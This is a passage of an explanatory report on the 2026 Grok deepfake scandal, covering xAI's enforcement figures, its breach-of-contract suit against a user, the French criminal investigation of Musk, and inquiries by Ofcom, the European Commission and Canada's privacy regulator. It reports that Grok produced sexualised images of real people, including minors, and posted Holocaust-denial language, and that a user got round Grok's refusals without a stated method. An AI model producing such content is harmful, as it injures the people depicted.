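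Researchers told *Wired* that the newer filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people since January, and fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation, which suggests that ordinary requests were failing more often. Henry Ajder, the deepfake expert who had doubted the paywall in January, acknowledged that the companies might have made changes but said Grok still fell short of other mainstream tools.

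ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the requests that *Wired* tried, while Gemini rejected one and fulfilled another. xAI and X did not reply to the magazine's questions about the material on Grok's website. Soon afterwards the images and videos disappeared from the site, and X took down the posts that linked to them because those posts broke its rules.

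## January to July 2026: what happened to users who made illegal images

The mildest consequence in X Safety's January warning to users was the removal of their posts, which X carried out after *Wired*'s findings in June. By July there was evidence that xAI had also suspended users and that police had arrested some, but nearly all of that evidence concerned images of children. Much less is known about what happened to users who made undressed images of adult women, although women were the main targets.

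### What the companies have disclosed

The first figures came from India. *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (Sam, 2026) reported on 12 January that X had blocked about 3,500 pieces of content there and deleted more than 600 accounts. Both numbers come from government sources, and "blocked" may mean only that X hid the material from people in India.

xAI gave its first enforcement figures on 14 July, in a lawsuit against one of its users. It told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives companies' reports of suspected CSAM and passes them to the police. It said that at least 244 arrests had resulted. As The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) points out, these are the company's own numbers,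 released in a case it chose to bring.

The figures suggest that xAI was doing a good deal of enforcement, but they are hard to connect to the January scandal. The passage from the complaint, which Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes at length, doesn't separate pictures Grok made from requests it refused or from illegal photographs that users uploaded. The count could include someone who uploaded a real abuse photograph even if Grok produced nothing. The Next Web treats the total as a measure of attempts to misuse Grok, which is plausible but goes further than xAI's wording.

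It is also unclear which accounts xAI counted. X Corp., which suspends accounts on X, is a separate company, so the total may leave out people who lost their X accounts over requests to @Grok.

The figures work out to about one arrest for every 300 reports. One person can be the subject of many reports and an investigation can take months, so the ratio doesn't show that the police ignored the rest. Techdirt says the police have arrested a number of people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. But xAI hasn't broken down the 244 arrests or, as far as is known, said how many led to convictions. Victims suing the company allege that it didn't share enough information about one suspect with the authorities, according to NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*.

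xAI described its reports to NCMEC as concerning suspected CSAM, so they say nothing about users who undressed adults. Neither xAI nor X has published a figure for how many of those users it suspended or reported to the police.

### The Irish police investigations

More is known about police work in Ireland, because senior officers answered questions about it in parliament. On 14 January Detective Chief Superintendent Barry Walsh, head of the national police force's cybercrime bureau, told the media committee that officers were investigating 200 reports. The Irish Post's *Oireachtas meeting hears gardaí are investigating 200 reports of Grok abuse images* quotes him as saying the reports involved "child sexual abuse material or child sexual abuse indicator material". The second term presumably covers images that point to abuse without being illegal themselves. The Journal's *Gardaí investigating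 200 reports of child sexual abuse material* reports that police confirmed Grok had generated all the images under investigation.

These investigations were at an early stage. Walsh said officers first had to assess whether the content was criminal and then, if possible, identify the people responsible. According to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí investigating 200 reports of child sexual abuse images generated by Grok*, he said this might lead to warrants, and that the police might investigate the images but not X itself. Some cases came from referrals, and officers found other images themselves.

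By 3 March the number of cases had risen to 244. Assistant Commissioner Angela Willis told parliament's committee on artificial intelligence that about half concerned child sexual abuse material. RTÉ's *Number of garda investigations into Grok AI rises to 244* calls them investigations. Holmes's *Grok management prosecutions for AI child abuse images not ruled out* calls them referrals, which would not all need to involve an identified suspect.

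The figures from the two hearings are hard to reconcile. Half of the 244 cases is 122, well below the 200 reports in January, all of which supposedly involved child abuse or indicator material. Officers may have assessed some of the images and found them legal, or Willis may have used a narrower definition than Walsh. The Irish Times' *Number of Garda investigations into Grok AI images rises to 244* (2026) adds that people had reported fewer than ten cases of AI-made intimate images of adults, which leaves more than 100 of the 244 cases unexplained.

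Few of the cases involved images of adults, even though outside counts found that @Grok's output consisted largely of sexualised pictures of women. This is probably partly because of how cases reach the police. American law requires companies to report child abuse images, and most referrals of such images to the Irish police come from NCMEC, according to the Irish Examiner. A picture of an adult is likely to reach the police only if the woman in it finds it and complains.

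Paul Murphy, an opposition member of parliament, asked Willis whether any of the investigations covered the companies' management as well as users. She replied that the police would go "wherever the evidence takes us", and Holmes reports that she suggested senior managers could face prosecution. No count of arrests or convictions from the Irish cases is public.

The 244 Irish cases are a different count from the 244 arrests in xAI's lawsuit, although the numbers happen to match.

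| Figure | Given by | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,500 items blocked, over 600 accounts deleted | Indian government sources | By 12 January | X's response to India's complaint |
| 200 reports under investigation | Irish police | By 14 January | Suspected child abuse or "indicator" images made with Grok |
| 244 cases | Irish police | By 3 March | Grok images, about half of them child abuse material |
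| 126 posts removed | X Corp. | By 6 March | CSAM and intimate images reported by Canadian users |
| 52,222 accounts suspended | xAI | 2026, to mid-July | Breaches of xAI's rules, with no breakdown |
| 73,604 reports to NCMEC | xAI | 2026, to mid-July | Suspected CSAM, with no breakdown |
| At least 244 arrests | xAI | 2026, to mid-July | Attributed to xAI's enforcement, with no breakdown |

### xAI's lawsuit against a user

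xAI sued Terry Wayne Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina. Police had arrested him in February, and the state's attorney general announced the arrest on 9 March. He faces eight felony charges of sexual exploitation of a minor, three second-degree and five third-degree, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He had not been convicted when xAI sued. The company says that Grok generated or altered "at least some" of the images behind the charges, according to The Verge's *xAI sues a man for using Grok to generate CSAM ‘deepfakes’*, so the criminal case may also involve material from elsewhere.

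xAI filed its 12-page complaint in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, in the Wichita Falls division. It alleges that between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026 Harwood uploaded ordinary photographs of numerous adults and minors to two Grok accounts and had the chatbot turn them into sexual images. It also alleges that he had used false identities to open accounts, and that he evaded Grok's safeguards after the chatbot had refused his requests on "numerous occasions".

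The claim is for breach of contract. xAI's terms forbid users from sexualising children and from undressing real people in images, and the company says Harwood broke both rules. xAI needs to prove only that he agreed to the terms and broke them, not that an image meets the criminal definition of CSAM. Techdirt points out that the argument therefore isn't limited to criminal conduct. xAI could make the same claim against someone who made an undressed image of an adult in a country where that was legal, although Musk's warning covered only "illegal content".

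xAI wants the court to declare that Harwood broke its terms, according to Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. It is also seeking unspecified damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok, as Aaj News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports.

xAI's remaining demand rests on an indemnity clause in the terms, under which users agree to cover the company's losses and legal costs from claims connected with their use of Grok. If one of the people in the pictures sued xAI and won, xAI would pay that person and then try to recover the money from Harwood. The clause doesn't prevent anyone from suing xAI, and a victim who never accepted the terms isn't bound by them.

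Harwood could dispute that the terms bind him. In KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said that courts are "inconsistent" about whether people are bound when a company updates its terms, and that much depends on what the screen looked like when they clicked. He was discussing a lawsuit against xAI, but xAI's case against Harwood also depends on its terms.

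The case went to Judge Reed O'Connor, whom Techdirt calls Musk's favourite judge. O'Connor had presided over two earlier suits related to Musk, and his 2023 financial disclosure listed Tesla stock, according to KQED. In its terms, X tells users to bring their lawsuits in the same federal district, and Goldman called that choice "a form of judge shopping".

O'Connor was already handling another xAI contract suit, against Ashley St. Clair, who says Grok made nonconsensual images of her. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports that xAI accuses her of breaching its terms by suing it in New York. By April she had asked the court to dismiss the case as "jurisdictional bullying". So months before xAI sued Harwood for allegedly making such images with Grok, it was enforcing its terms against a woman who had complained about them.

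The Next Web reported that Harwood had not publicly responded to the civil complaint by 16 July. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and xAI's account of what he did remains an allegation.

### Carrying out the threat or shifting the blame

The complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's January warning, and Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to follow through on it. This reading has some merit, since xAI has named a defendant and is seeking money and a permanent ban, which goes beyond the warnings of early January.

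But Musk had threatened users with the same consequences that uploaders face, and platforms do not usually sue uploaders. Techdirt could not recall any platform suing a user for using its own tools. The closest precedent Tech Brew found was a 2024 suit in which Microsoft accused a group of stealing access keys and hacking an image generator it offered to customers. There is no evidence that Harwood hacked Grok in that sense. Police had arrested him about five months before xAI sued, so he already faced the most serious consequence a user could expect.

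xAI may have sued Harwood to protect itself. It was defending several lawsuits over Grok's images at the time, and its complaint called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". The Next Web says the filing "produces a defendant who is not xAI" while courts elsewhere consider whether xAI should be a defendant. Techdirt objects that the complaint leaves out xAI's role in building Grok and Musk's role in promoting it.

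xAI's demands support this reading. None of the money it seeks would go to the people in the pictures. Techdirt saw no sign that Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so the indemnity might not yet have any costs to cover. A private individual probably couldn't pay a large award, and a ruling that users must pay such costs could be worth more to xAI than anything it collected from him. Still, lawyers often invoke every clause that might help their client, so the indemnity claim alone is weak evidence of motive.

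Both readings could be true, since one suit could punish a user and improve xAI's own legal position. Tech Brew wrote that a win could set a precedent that users are responsible for what they do with an AI product's built-in features. The precedent would probably be narrow, because a ruling on the contract between xAI and Harwood wouldn't decide what xAI owes a victim. It would be even weaker if Harwood didn't defend himself and xAI won by default, which one Techdirt reader raised as a possibility. The court might then never hear arguments against applying the indemnity clause to an ordinary user.

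### What the suit implies for Musk's denial

xAI alleges in a lawsuit that a user generated CSAM with Grok. Six months before the suit, Musk had written that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok. The Next Web compares the two statements and says the company's public position "has moved some distance".

The dates don't show that Musk's denial was false when he made it. The alleged conduct ran from 37 days before his post of 14 January to 35 days after it. News reports on the complaint don't date any individual image, so Grok may have made the first sexual image of a child for Harwood after Musk posted. Even if it made one in December, the suit doesn't show that anyone had told Musk. Also, xAI's phrase "sexually explicit" doesn't necessarily mean naked.

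The suit is harder to reconcile with Musk's claim that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. xAI itself says that Grok refused many of Harwood's requests but still produced illegal images. Harwood's alleged evasion arguably fits the "adversarial hacking" that Musk had allowed for, but Musk had also said that xAI fixed such bugs immediately. If Grok was still making these images for Harwood in mid-February, its safeguards were still failing a month after that assurance.

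The refusals also gave xAI a reason to look at Harwood's accounts. If they began in December, he could keep using Grok for weeks after its filters had flagged his requests. xAI may have closed one of his two accounts during that time, but the published details don't show when it acted.

The Irish evidence is closer in time to Musk's post, because Walsh told parliament about the 200 reports on the same day. The reports concerned suspected material, and he did not say how many of the images showed naked children. Most such reports reach the Irish police through NCMEC, so some of the 200 may have begun as reports from X or xAI. If so, someone there had flagged Grok images as suspected child abuse material before Musk's denial, though that person may not have told him.

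## February to September 2026: French prosecutors investigate Musk himself

In March 2026 a senior Irish police officer left open whether the companies' managers might face prosecution along with Grok's users. Prosecutors in Paris had already searched X's French office on 3 February and summoned Musk for questioning. In May they asked judges to place him under formal investigation (*mise en examen*), the step in which a French judge names someone as a suspect. The judges can refuse, and being placed under formal investigation is not a conviction.

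### How a case about algorithms came to cover Grok

The investigation began a year before the scandal. Laure Beccuau (2025), the chief prosecutor in Paris, said her cybercrime section received two reports on 12 January 2025, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official at a public institution. Both alleged that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference. After consulting researchers and public bodies, her office assigned the case to the gendarmerie that July. At that point the two suspected offences were tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one. Both come from the part of the penal code on computer hacking, so applying them to a company's own ranking system is unusual.

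Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that Musk denied these accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation "politically motivated". According to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026), he has been defiant since the prosecutors asked for access to X's recommendation engine and data on users' posts.

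Prosecutors added complicity over child abuse images to their investigation in November 2025, before the surge in Grok's pictures. They had noticed that X's reports of such material in France to NCMEC, the American clearing house, fell by 81.4% between June and October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk’s X Offices in France* says they linked the drop to a change in X's detection tool. The drop doesn't show that there was less material, because X may have been finding less of it. This part of the case began with X's detection of ordinary uploads, so it isn't only about Grok.

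Grok's output then added Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes to the investigation. In a widely shared French post, Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus. Holocaust deniers have long used this language, and Holocaust denial is a crime in France (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity" in spreading child*). Grok later posted that its reply had been wrong. On 2 January 2026, the day French ministers made their own referral, the lawmakers Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel complained to the prosecutors about the sexual deepfakes. The prosecutor's office told Durand, Herrero and Marzolf that it would investigate those too (*France*, 2026).

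### The search and the summons

Gendarmes searched X's Paris office on 3 February, with support from the EU police agency Europol. The French law firm DDG says the gendarmes wanted data on content moderation, technical information about X's algorithms, material on Grok, and internal documents about governance and decisions. The documents about decisions could matter most for Musk, because a case against him would depend on what he did himself.

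In her statement that day, Beccuau (2026) announced that her office had summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, for voluntary interviews on 20 April. It had also called X employees as witnesses. She described Musk as X's de facto manager and Yaccarino as its legal manager "at the time of the events". In French law, a de facto manager is someone who runs a company without formally holding the position. Yaccarino had left five months before the surge in undressed images, although the press had first reported requests for such images while she was still chief executive.

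Beccuau called the investigation "constructive" at that stage. The interviews would let the two explain their position and any steps they planned to take to comply with French law.

X's Global Government Affairs account called the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theater" that served "illegitimate political objectives", according to a report on LexisNexis. The account called the allegations "baseless" and said X "categorically denies any wrongdoing". Musk called the French action a "political attack", according to BNN Bloomberg's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*.

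### The suspicion about the companies' value

On 17 March, the prosecutors told the US Department of Justice that they suspected the scandal had been created deliberately. According to Moho Amer (2026), they went through France's office for international legal cooperation and also contacted the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The newspaper *Le Monde* reported this on 20 March, and the prosecutors confirmed it the next day. They said the controversy "may have been deliberately generated in order to artificially boost the value" of X and xAI before the stock market listing planned for June. Petrequin quotes them as adding that X was "clearly losing momentum" at the time.

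The prosecutors' evidence included Musk's posts. *Le Monde* reported that prosecutors interpreted several of them as "incitements to generate non-consensual images", according to BNN Bloomberg. The newspaper described posts in which he used many emojis to express delight at Grok's ability to undress people in images, and the picture of himself in a bikini. The prosecutors do not appear to have published the reports they sent to Washington or any internal company document that supports those reports.

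"Incitements" is a strong word for the jokes the press has described, since Musk didn't ask anyone in them to make a picture of a person who had not agreed. His laughing reply to the user whose feed was full of women in bikinis comes closer to approval.

It is even harder to show that he posted the jokes to raise the companies' value, though some circumstances are consistent with that motive. SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February, a few weeks after the scandal, and sold shares to the public in June. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, and investors may pay more for an AI company that is gaining users.

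However, downloads don't measure a company's value, and some of the new users may have come because Grok was in the news or because they wanted its other features. The increase also doesn't show what anyone intended beforehand. Because of the scandal, three countries blocked Grok, regulators opened investigations that could end in large fines, and SpaceX had to warn its investors about the "spicy" mode. Anyone who planned the controversy would have had to expect the benefits of the attention to outweigh these consequences.

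Musk could have made that bet, but the posts would make just as much sense if he found the pictures funny and had no plan. A stronger case would need evidence such as messages or valuation documents in which people at the companies treated the controversy as useful. The prosecutors have not said they have such evidence, and they said only that the controversy "may have" been deliberate. None of the suspected offences they listed in May concerned investors or share prices.

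Musk responded to coverage of the suspicion by calling the prosecutors "mentally retarded" in a post in French, according to News Central's *France Probes Musk Over X Deepfake Controversy*. A later AFP story, carried by Malay Mail (2026), says he made the insult after the February search. March is more likely, because The Connexion's *Elon Musk criticises French officials after they share information with US counterparts* also reports that he attacked the prosecutors after they contacted Washington.

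### The American refusal and the empty chairs in April

In mid-April the Justice Department told France it would not help with the investigation of X, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. In a two-page letter quoted by Petrequin, the department described the French requests as an attempt to draw the United States into "a politically charged criminal proceeding". It accused France of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution" the business of a social media platform. Musk welcomed the report and wrote, "This needs to stop".

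This refusal probably hurt the investigation more than Musk's insults did. Most of the people and records that could show what he knew are in the United States, where French investigators cannot question anyone or seize documents on their own authority.

Neither Musk nor Yaccarino appeared on 20 April. The prosecutors told AFP that they had "taken note of the absence of the first people summoned" and that this would not stop them from continuing (*Elon Musk snubs Paris prosecutors' summons over X and Grok*, 2026). Nova News reported that Delaporte later made the same point and praised the investigators' work in a "complex and sensitive case".

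Musk had a practical reason to stay away. Uren (2026) points out in *Musk Snubs French Authorities* that France has pressured technology executives before, most famously Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging app Telegram. French police arrested Durov in August 2024 as he got off his plane near Paris. A judge then placed him under formal investigation and judicial supervision over crimes that Telegram had allegedly allowed.

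### The request to the judges in May

On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which they announced the next day. This put investigating judges in charge of the case. It had been a criminal investigation from the start, although *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France as prosecutors escalate X's AI* (Davies, 2026) describes the step as an escalation to a criminal probe. French prosecutors work in a hierarchy under the justice minister, who may not give them instructions in individual cases. Investigating judges are independent and must look for evidence in a suspect's favour as well as against.

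On 7 May, Beccuau (2026) said her office was asking the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp. under formal investigation. Because the request names both X Corp. and xAI, neither company can simply blame the other. The judges can agree only if they find serious or consistent evidence that a suspect may have taken part in an offence.

The judges would normally summon the suspects and hear them before placing them under formal investigation. If Musk stayed away again, the judges could issue a warrant with the same legal effect, so he can't avoid formal investigation just by refusing to travel, the way he avoided the April interview.

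Beccuau's list contains nine suspected offences. Several carry the added allegation that an "organised group" committed them, which raises the maximum penalty.

| Suspected offence | In the case since | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a data-processing system | July 2025 | X's algorithm |
| Fraudulent extraction of data | July 2025 | X's algorithm |
| Complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images | November 2025 | Drop in X's reports to NCMEC |
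| Denial of crimes against humanity | By February 2026 | Grok's post about Auschwitz |
| Spreading sexual deepfakes without consent | January 2026 | Grok's images |
| Running an online platform to enable illicit transactions | By February 2026 | Not explained |
| Collecting personal data by unlawful means | By May 2026 | Not explained |
| Processing personal data without proper security | By May 2026 | Not explained |
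| Breaching the secrecy of electronic correspondence | By May 2026 | Not explained |

Only some of this concerns the January scandal. The statement does not link particular offences to particular suspects, so the list does not show that prosecutors suspect Musk personally of all nine.

### Complicity and the responsibility of users

Under the French penal code, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offence, or who provokes one through specific means, such as a promise, an order or an abuse of authority. A laughing emoji is very unlikely to count as any of these means, so prosecutors would probably argue that Musk knowingly helped. Courts can punish an accomplice as severely as the main offender.

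Musk's warning in early January had placed responsibility on users. But complicity means knowingly helping someone else commit an offence, so the user's guilt is no defence for the company. Prosecutors have to establish that someone committed the main offence. They also have to show that the accomplice knew about it. A man who lends his neighbour a ladder for a burglary may be an accomplice if he knows about the burglary, but not if he thinks the neighbour is cleaning the gutters.

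Knowledge is likely to be the hardest thing to prove. The evidence against the companies is fairly good on this point, since they say they knew about the misuse on 28 December and they left @Grok's image tools open to everyone until 8 January. Musk's warning of 3 January shows he knew by then that people might use Grok illegally. But he was threatening anyone who did so, which is weaker evidence than an admission that he knew someone had.

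Musk's statement of 14 January, in which he denied knowing of any naked images of children made by Grok, could also come up in court. Someone accused of complicity in distributing child abuse images can defend himself by showing that he didn't know about them. Prosecutors could respond by citing the warnings that had reached his companies and the press by that date. They would also need to link the offence to something he did, such as deciding to launch a feature or keep it running, because French courts do not usually treat inaction alone as complicity.

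For deepfakes, the prosecutors list spreading the images as the offence and do not mention complicity. They may therefore be able to treat xAI or X as the main offender, since xAI's own account posted the pictures. That would contradict Musk's position more directly than a complicity charge, because it would not depend on a user having committed the main offence.

In August, Godard (2026) reported in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* that French magistrates were considering a similar idea for X as a whole. They would treat the network as a co-author of its users' offences instead of a host, which could expose it to heavier penalties or even a block in France. Godard, who writes for a site about Apple products, relied on other press reports and presented the plan as unconfirmed. French and European law protect hosts that play no active part in selecting or approving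 what they carry. Removing this protection would be a radical change for ordinary posts, but a much smaller one for Grok's pictures, since xAI's model made them.

### Musk's charge that the case is political

On 8 May, the day after the prosecutors announced the judicial investigation, Musk called them "faker than a chocolate euro" and "gayer than a flamingo in a neon tutu" in another post in French, according to Malay Mail. The campaign group Stop Homophobie filed a criminal complaint against him for publicly insulting people because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. This complaint is separate from the investigation of X.

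Musk's claim of political motives has some basis. Politicians made several of the complaints behind the case, and Delaporte is a Socialist member of parliament. The original allegations concerned X's influence on French politics, an area where prosecutors run the greatest risk of interfering with lawful speech. Beccuau said in both 2026 statements that she wanted platforms to comply with French law, which gives some support to the Justice Department's complaint about regulation through prosecution.

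But the same cybercrime section has investigated TikTok, Telegram and the French-language website Coco, Petrequin reports, so it did not single out Musk or American companies. The sexual images and the post about Auschwitz existed whatever Delaporte's reasons for objecting to them, and France has laws against both kinds of content. Musk's replies, including "Political attack", "This needs to stop" and the two insults, were all about the prosecutors and their motives. He did not explain in any of them why French law should not apply to Grok's pictures.

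### A prosecutor's book, and the judges' silence

Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, sent the March reports to the American authorities and led the investigation in which police arrested Durov. Her publisher scheduled *Cybercombattante*, her book about her work, for 2 September. Noude (2026) wrote *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* for the Beninese outlet La Nouvelle Tribune before the book's publication. Noude says that in the book Brousse describes her struggle with Musk and calls for him to be placed under formal investigation, and quotes her as saying that she has far more to lose than to gain.

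The book did not change Musk's legal position, because her office had already made the same request in May. But it may help his lawyers argue that her office had made up its mind, because in it she argues for action against a suspect while the case is still open. Noude adds that the office had announced it was closing its X account and moving to LinkedIn and Instagram, which Musk's side could also cite.

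The investigating judges, not Brousse, decide whether Musk becomes a formal suspect. By early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported that the judges had granted the prosecutors' request, refused it or issued a warrant.

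## June to December 2026: regulators examine the company's duties

A French court could convict Musk of complicity only with evidence of what he knew and did. Regulators in Britain, the EU and Canada had a simpler task, because under their laws a company can be at fault for failing to assess or reduce a risk, no matter who typed the requests to Grok. By early December 2026, only the Canadian regulator had reached a conclusion, and it found against both X Corp. and xAI.

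Ofcom, the European Commission and the Canadian regulator were investigating companies, and their main documents on these cases do not name Musk. But the Canadian report addresses his argument about users, because X Corp. and xAI relied on the same argument in their defence.

| Regulator | Opened | Investigating | Law | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | X | Online Safety Act | Open, no provisional decision |
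| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January | X Corp. and xAI | Canada's privacy law for businesses | Found breaches on 11 June, still monitoring |
| European Commission | 26 January | X | Digital Services Act | Open, no preliminary findings announced |
| Information Commissioner's Office (Britain) | 3 February | X and xAI | Data protection law | No decision announced |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | February | X | EU data protection law | No decision announced |

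### Ofcom narrows its case

X had responded to Ofcom's investigation by pointing to its warning to users, which did not address most of what Ofcom was investigating. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator's running page on the case, sets out the duties of the company that provides X in Britain. The company must assess the risk of illegal content on the network, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering intimate image abuse and CSAM, and remove such content swiftly once it knows about it. Punishing users might deter some of them, but it doesn't show that X had considered what people could do with Grok before making it available to them.

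X has had to assess these risks since March 2025, before @Grok could edit other people's photographs.

The public can't check whether X carried out the assessment. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a 4 February reply to a question about enforcement, confirms that the regulator had sent no contravention notices to X or xAI and had not penalised X for failing to complete a risk assessment. But Ofcom refused to say whether X had submitted one, because the law bars it from disclosing information it obtains from companies in this way. Platforms must complete the assessment but must give it to Ofcom only if formally asked.

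A more serious limit concerned the Grok app and website. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if it meets three conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, pictures the chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally covered only if people can share them with its other users or if they are pornographic, in which case the service must keep children away from them.

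Ofcom concluded that it was "currently unable" to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was not investigating xAI, though it was considering a separate case about whether the company's age checks kept children away from pornography. People can share pictures from Grok's website through links, which might seem to bring some of those pictures within the Online Safety Act, but Ofcom did not discuss these links in its explanation.

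The Online Safety Act was therefore close to Musk's position on pictures that someone made in the app and kept. The police could pursue the user if the picture was illegal, but Ofcom couldn't pursue xAI for allowing the app to make it. According to Ofcom, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent became an offence on 6 February. Ofcom said that any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament.

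Kendall had asked Ofcom in January for an update within days. Nine months later, on 14 October, Ofcom announced that it was narrowing the case to illegal content and setting aside the question of whether X protected children from pornography. It had found that some users X had not verified as adults could see age-restricted pornography. X changed its system as soon as Ofcom raised the fault, which was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. Ofcom made no finding on X's child protection duties and said it might return to them.

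X can't fairly present this as a decision in its favour over Grok, because the remaining part of the case covers intimate images and CSAM, the main complaint in January. But Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not decided whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. If it finds such grounds, it must send X a provisional notice and consider the company's reply before making a final decision. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year, and it does not appear to have done so by 5 December.

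### The European Commission and the missing assessments

The restrictions X announced in mid-January evidently didn't satisfy the European Commission, which opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks of adding Grok to X "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm. It had opened another investigation in 2023, which it now widened to cover the systems that recommend posts to users.

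The Commission listed the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being among the risks from Grok that X had to assess and reduce under the Digital Services Act. X must also send the Commission a special risk assessment before it launches any feature with a critical impact on those risks. Without that rule, a platform could release a dangerous feature just after its annual report and not have to account for it until the next one. If X sent no special assessment for Grok's features, better filters in January could limit the harm but couldn't make up for that omission.

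X might argue that adding Grok's features did not have a critical impact, but that would be hard to defend for photo editing. The "Edit Image" button arrived in December 2025, seven months after the press first reported that people were using @Grok to undress women.

X's published reports suggest that it hadn't thought about Grok in this way. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle describes a forthcoming study which found that none of the three annual risk reports X has produced under the act mentioned Grok or assessed it as a possible risk. The omission matters most in any report X wrote after August 2024, when Grok could first make images.

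Vergnolle examined the legal and technical connections between X and Grok and concluded that X should have included every version of Grok in its risk assessment, because each is either part of X's service or a related system. X could argue that Grok is xAI's product and that the duty to assess risks applies only to X's own service. Vergnolle's conclusion is strongest for the Grok chat inside X, which X Corp. provides, and also strong for @Grok, which publishes its pictures on X. The standalone website is a harder case, though the "Edit Image" button on X sent users there.

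Vergnolle also found that X took a narrow view of protecting minors in its reports, concentrating on users' ages and children's access to the platform. In one report, X acknowledged that CSAM was a "highly adversarial area" but judged the risk to be under control and classed its spread as a "low risk item". A low rating may be defensible if it takes the platform's existing controls into account, but X could not have considered how well those controls would deal with Grok's pictures if it left Grok out.

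Her criticism of Grok's safeguards is less measured. She writes that at least 23,000 CSAM images spread on X, but that estimate was not a count of illegal images. This mistake doesn't affect her analysis of X's reports, which depends on the reports' statements about Grok.

The Commission may take a long time to decide the Grok case, in which it does not appear to have announced even preliminary findings. On 3 December it announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta can now examine the file and reply. Only then can the Commission issue a final decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

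X would probably challenge a fine over Grok in court. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly because X's blue checkmarks could mislead users, and X is already contesting that fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The department had refused in April to help the French prosecutors. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the EU had a "sovereign right" to write laws to protect European citizens and that the Commission was ready to defend its position.

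### Canada rejects the argument about users

In June, the office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, found that neither X Corp. nor xAI had valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes. It also found that a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate. Dufresne had opened the investigation on 15 January, the day after Musk's denial.

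Canada's privacy law for businesses protects information about identifiable people. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that a fake nude counts as personal information because it appears to be about a particular person, even if what it shows is false.

The law requires express consent when information is sensitive, when its use goes beyond what people would reasonably expect, or when it creates a real risk of significant harm. All three conditions applied. Someone who posts a holiday photograph for friends doesn't expect a stranger to turn it into a sexualised deepfake, and the result can damage the person's reputation or lead to blackmail.

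X Corp. and xAI said they had no process for obtaining consent and did not need one. According to X Corp., when someone tells @Grok to make a picture, any use of personal information is "initiated and determined by the user". xAI argued that the person who enters the prompt is the one who collects, uses or discloses the information. Both companies also said the privacy law did not require them to obtain consent because users had "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

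This was a legal version of the position Musk had taken on 3 January. The Commissioner rejected it, partly because of the companies' privacy policies. Under its policy, xAI may collect the text and images people give Grok, as well as Grok's answers, to provide its service. X Corp.'s policy covers the collection of users' posts and interactions. Users chose the photographs and wrote the requests, but the companies collected that information and enabled its use in a commercial product.

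On its own, this reasoning could apply to many services. An online photo editor also collects and processes its customers' pictures, and hardly anyone thinks it should have to contact everyone in a group photograph before brightening the background. The finding is easier to defend because the Commissioner also considered how harmful the use was and whether the companies could have prevented it.

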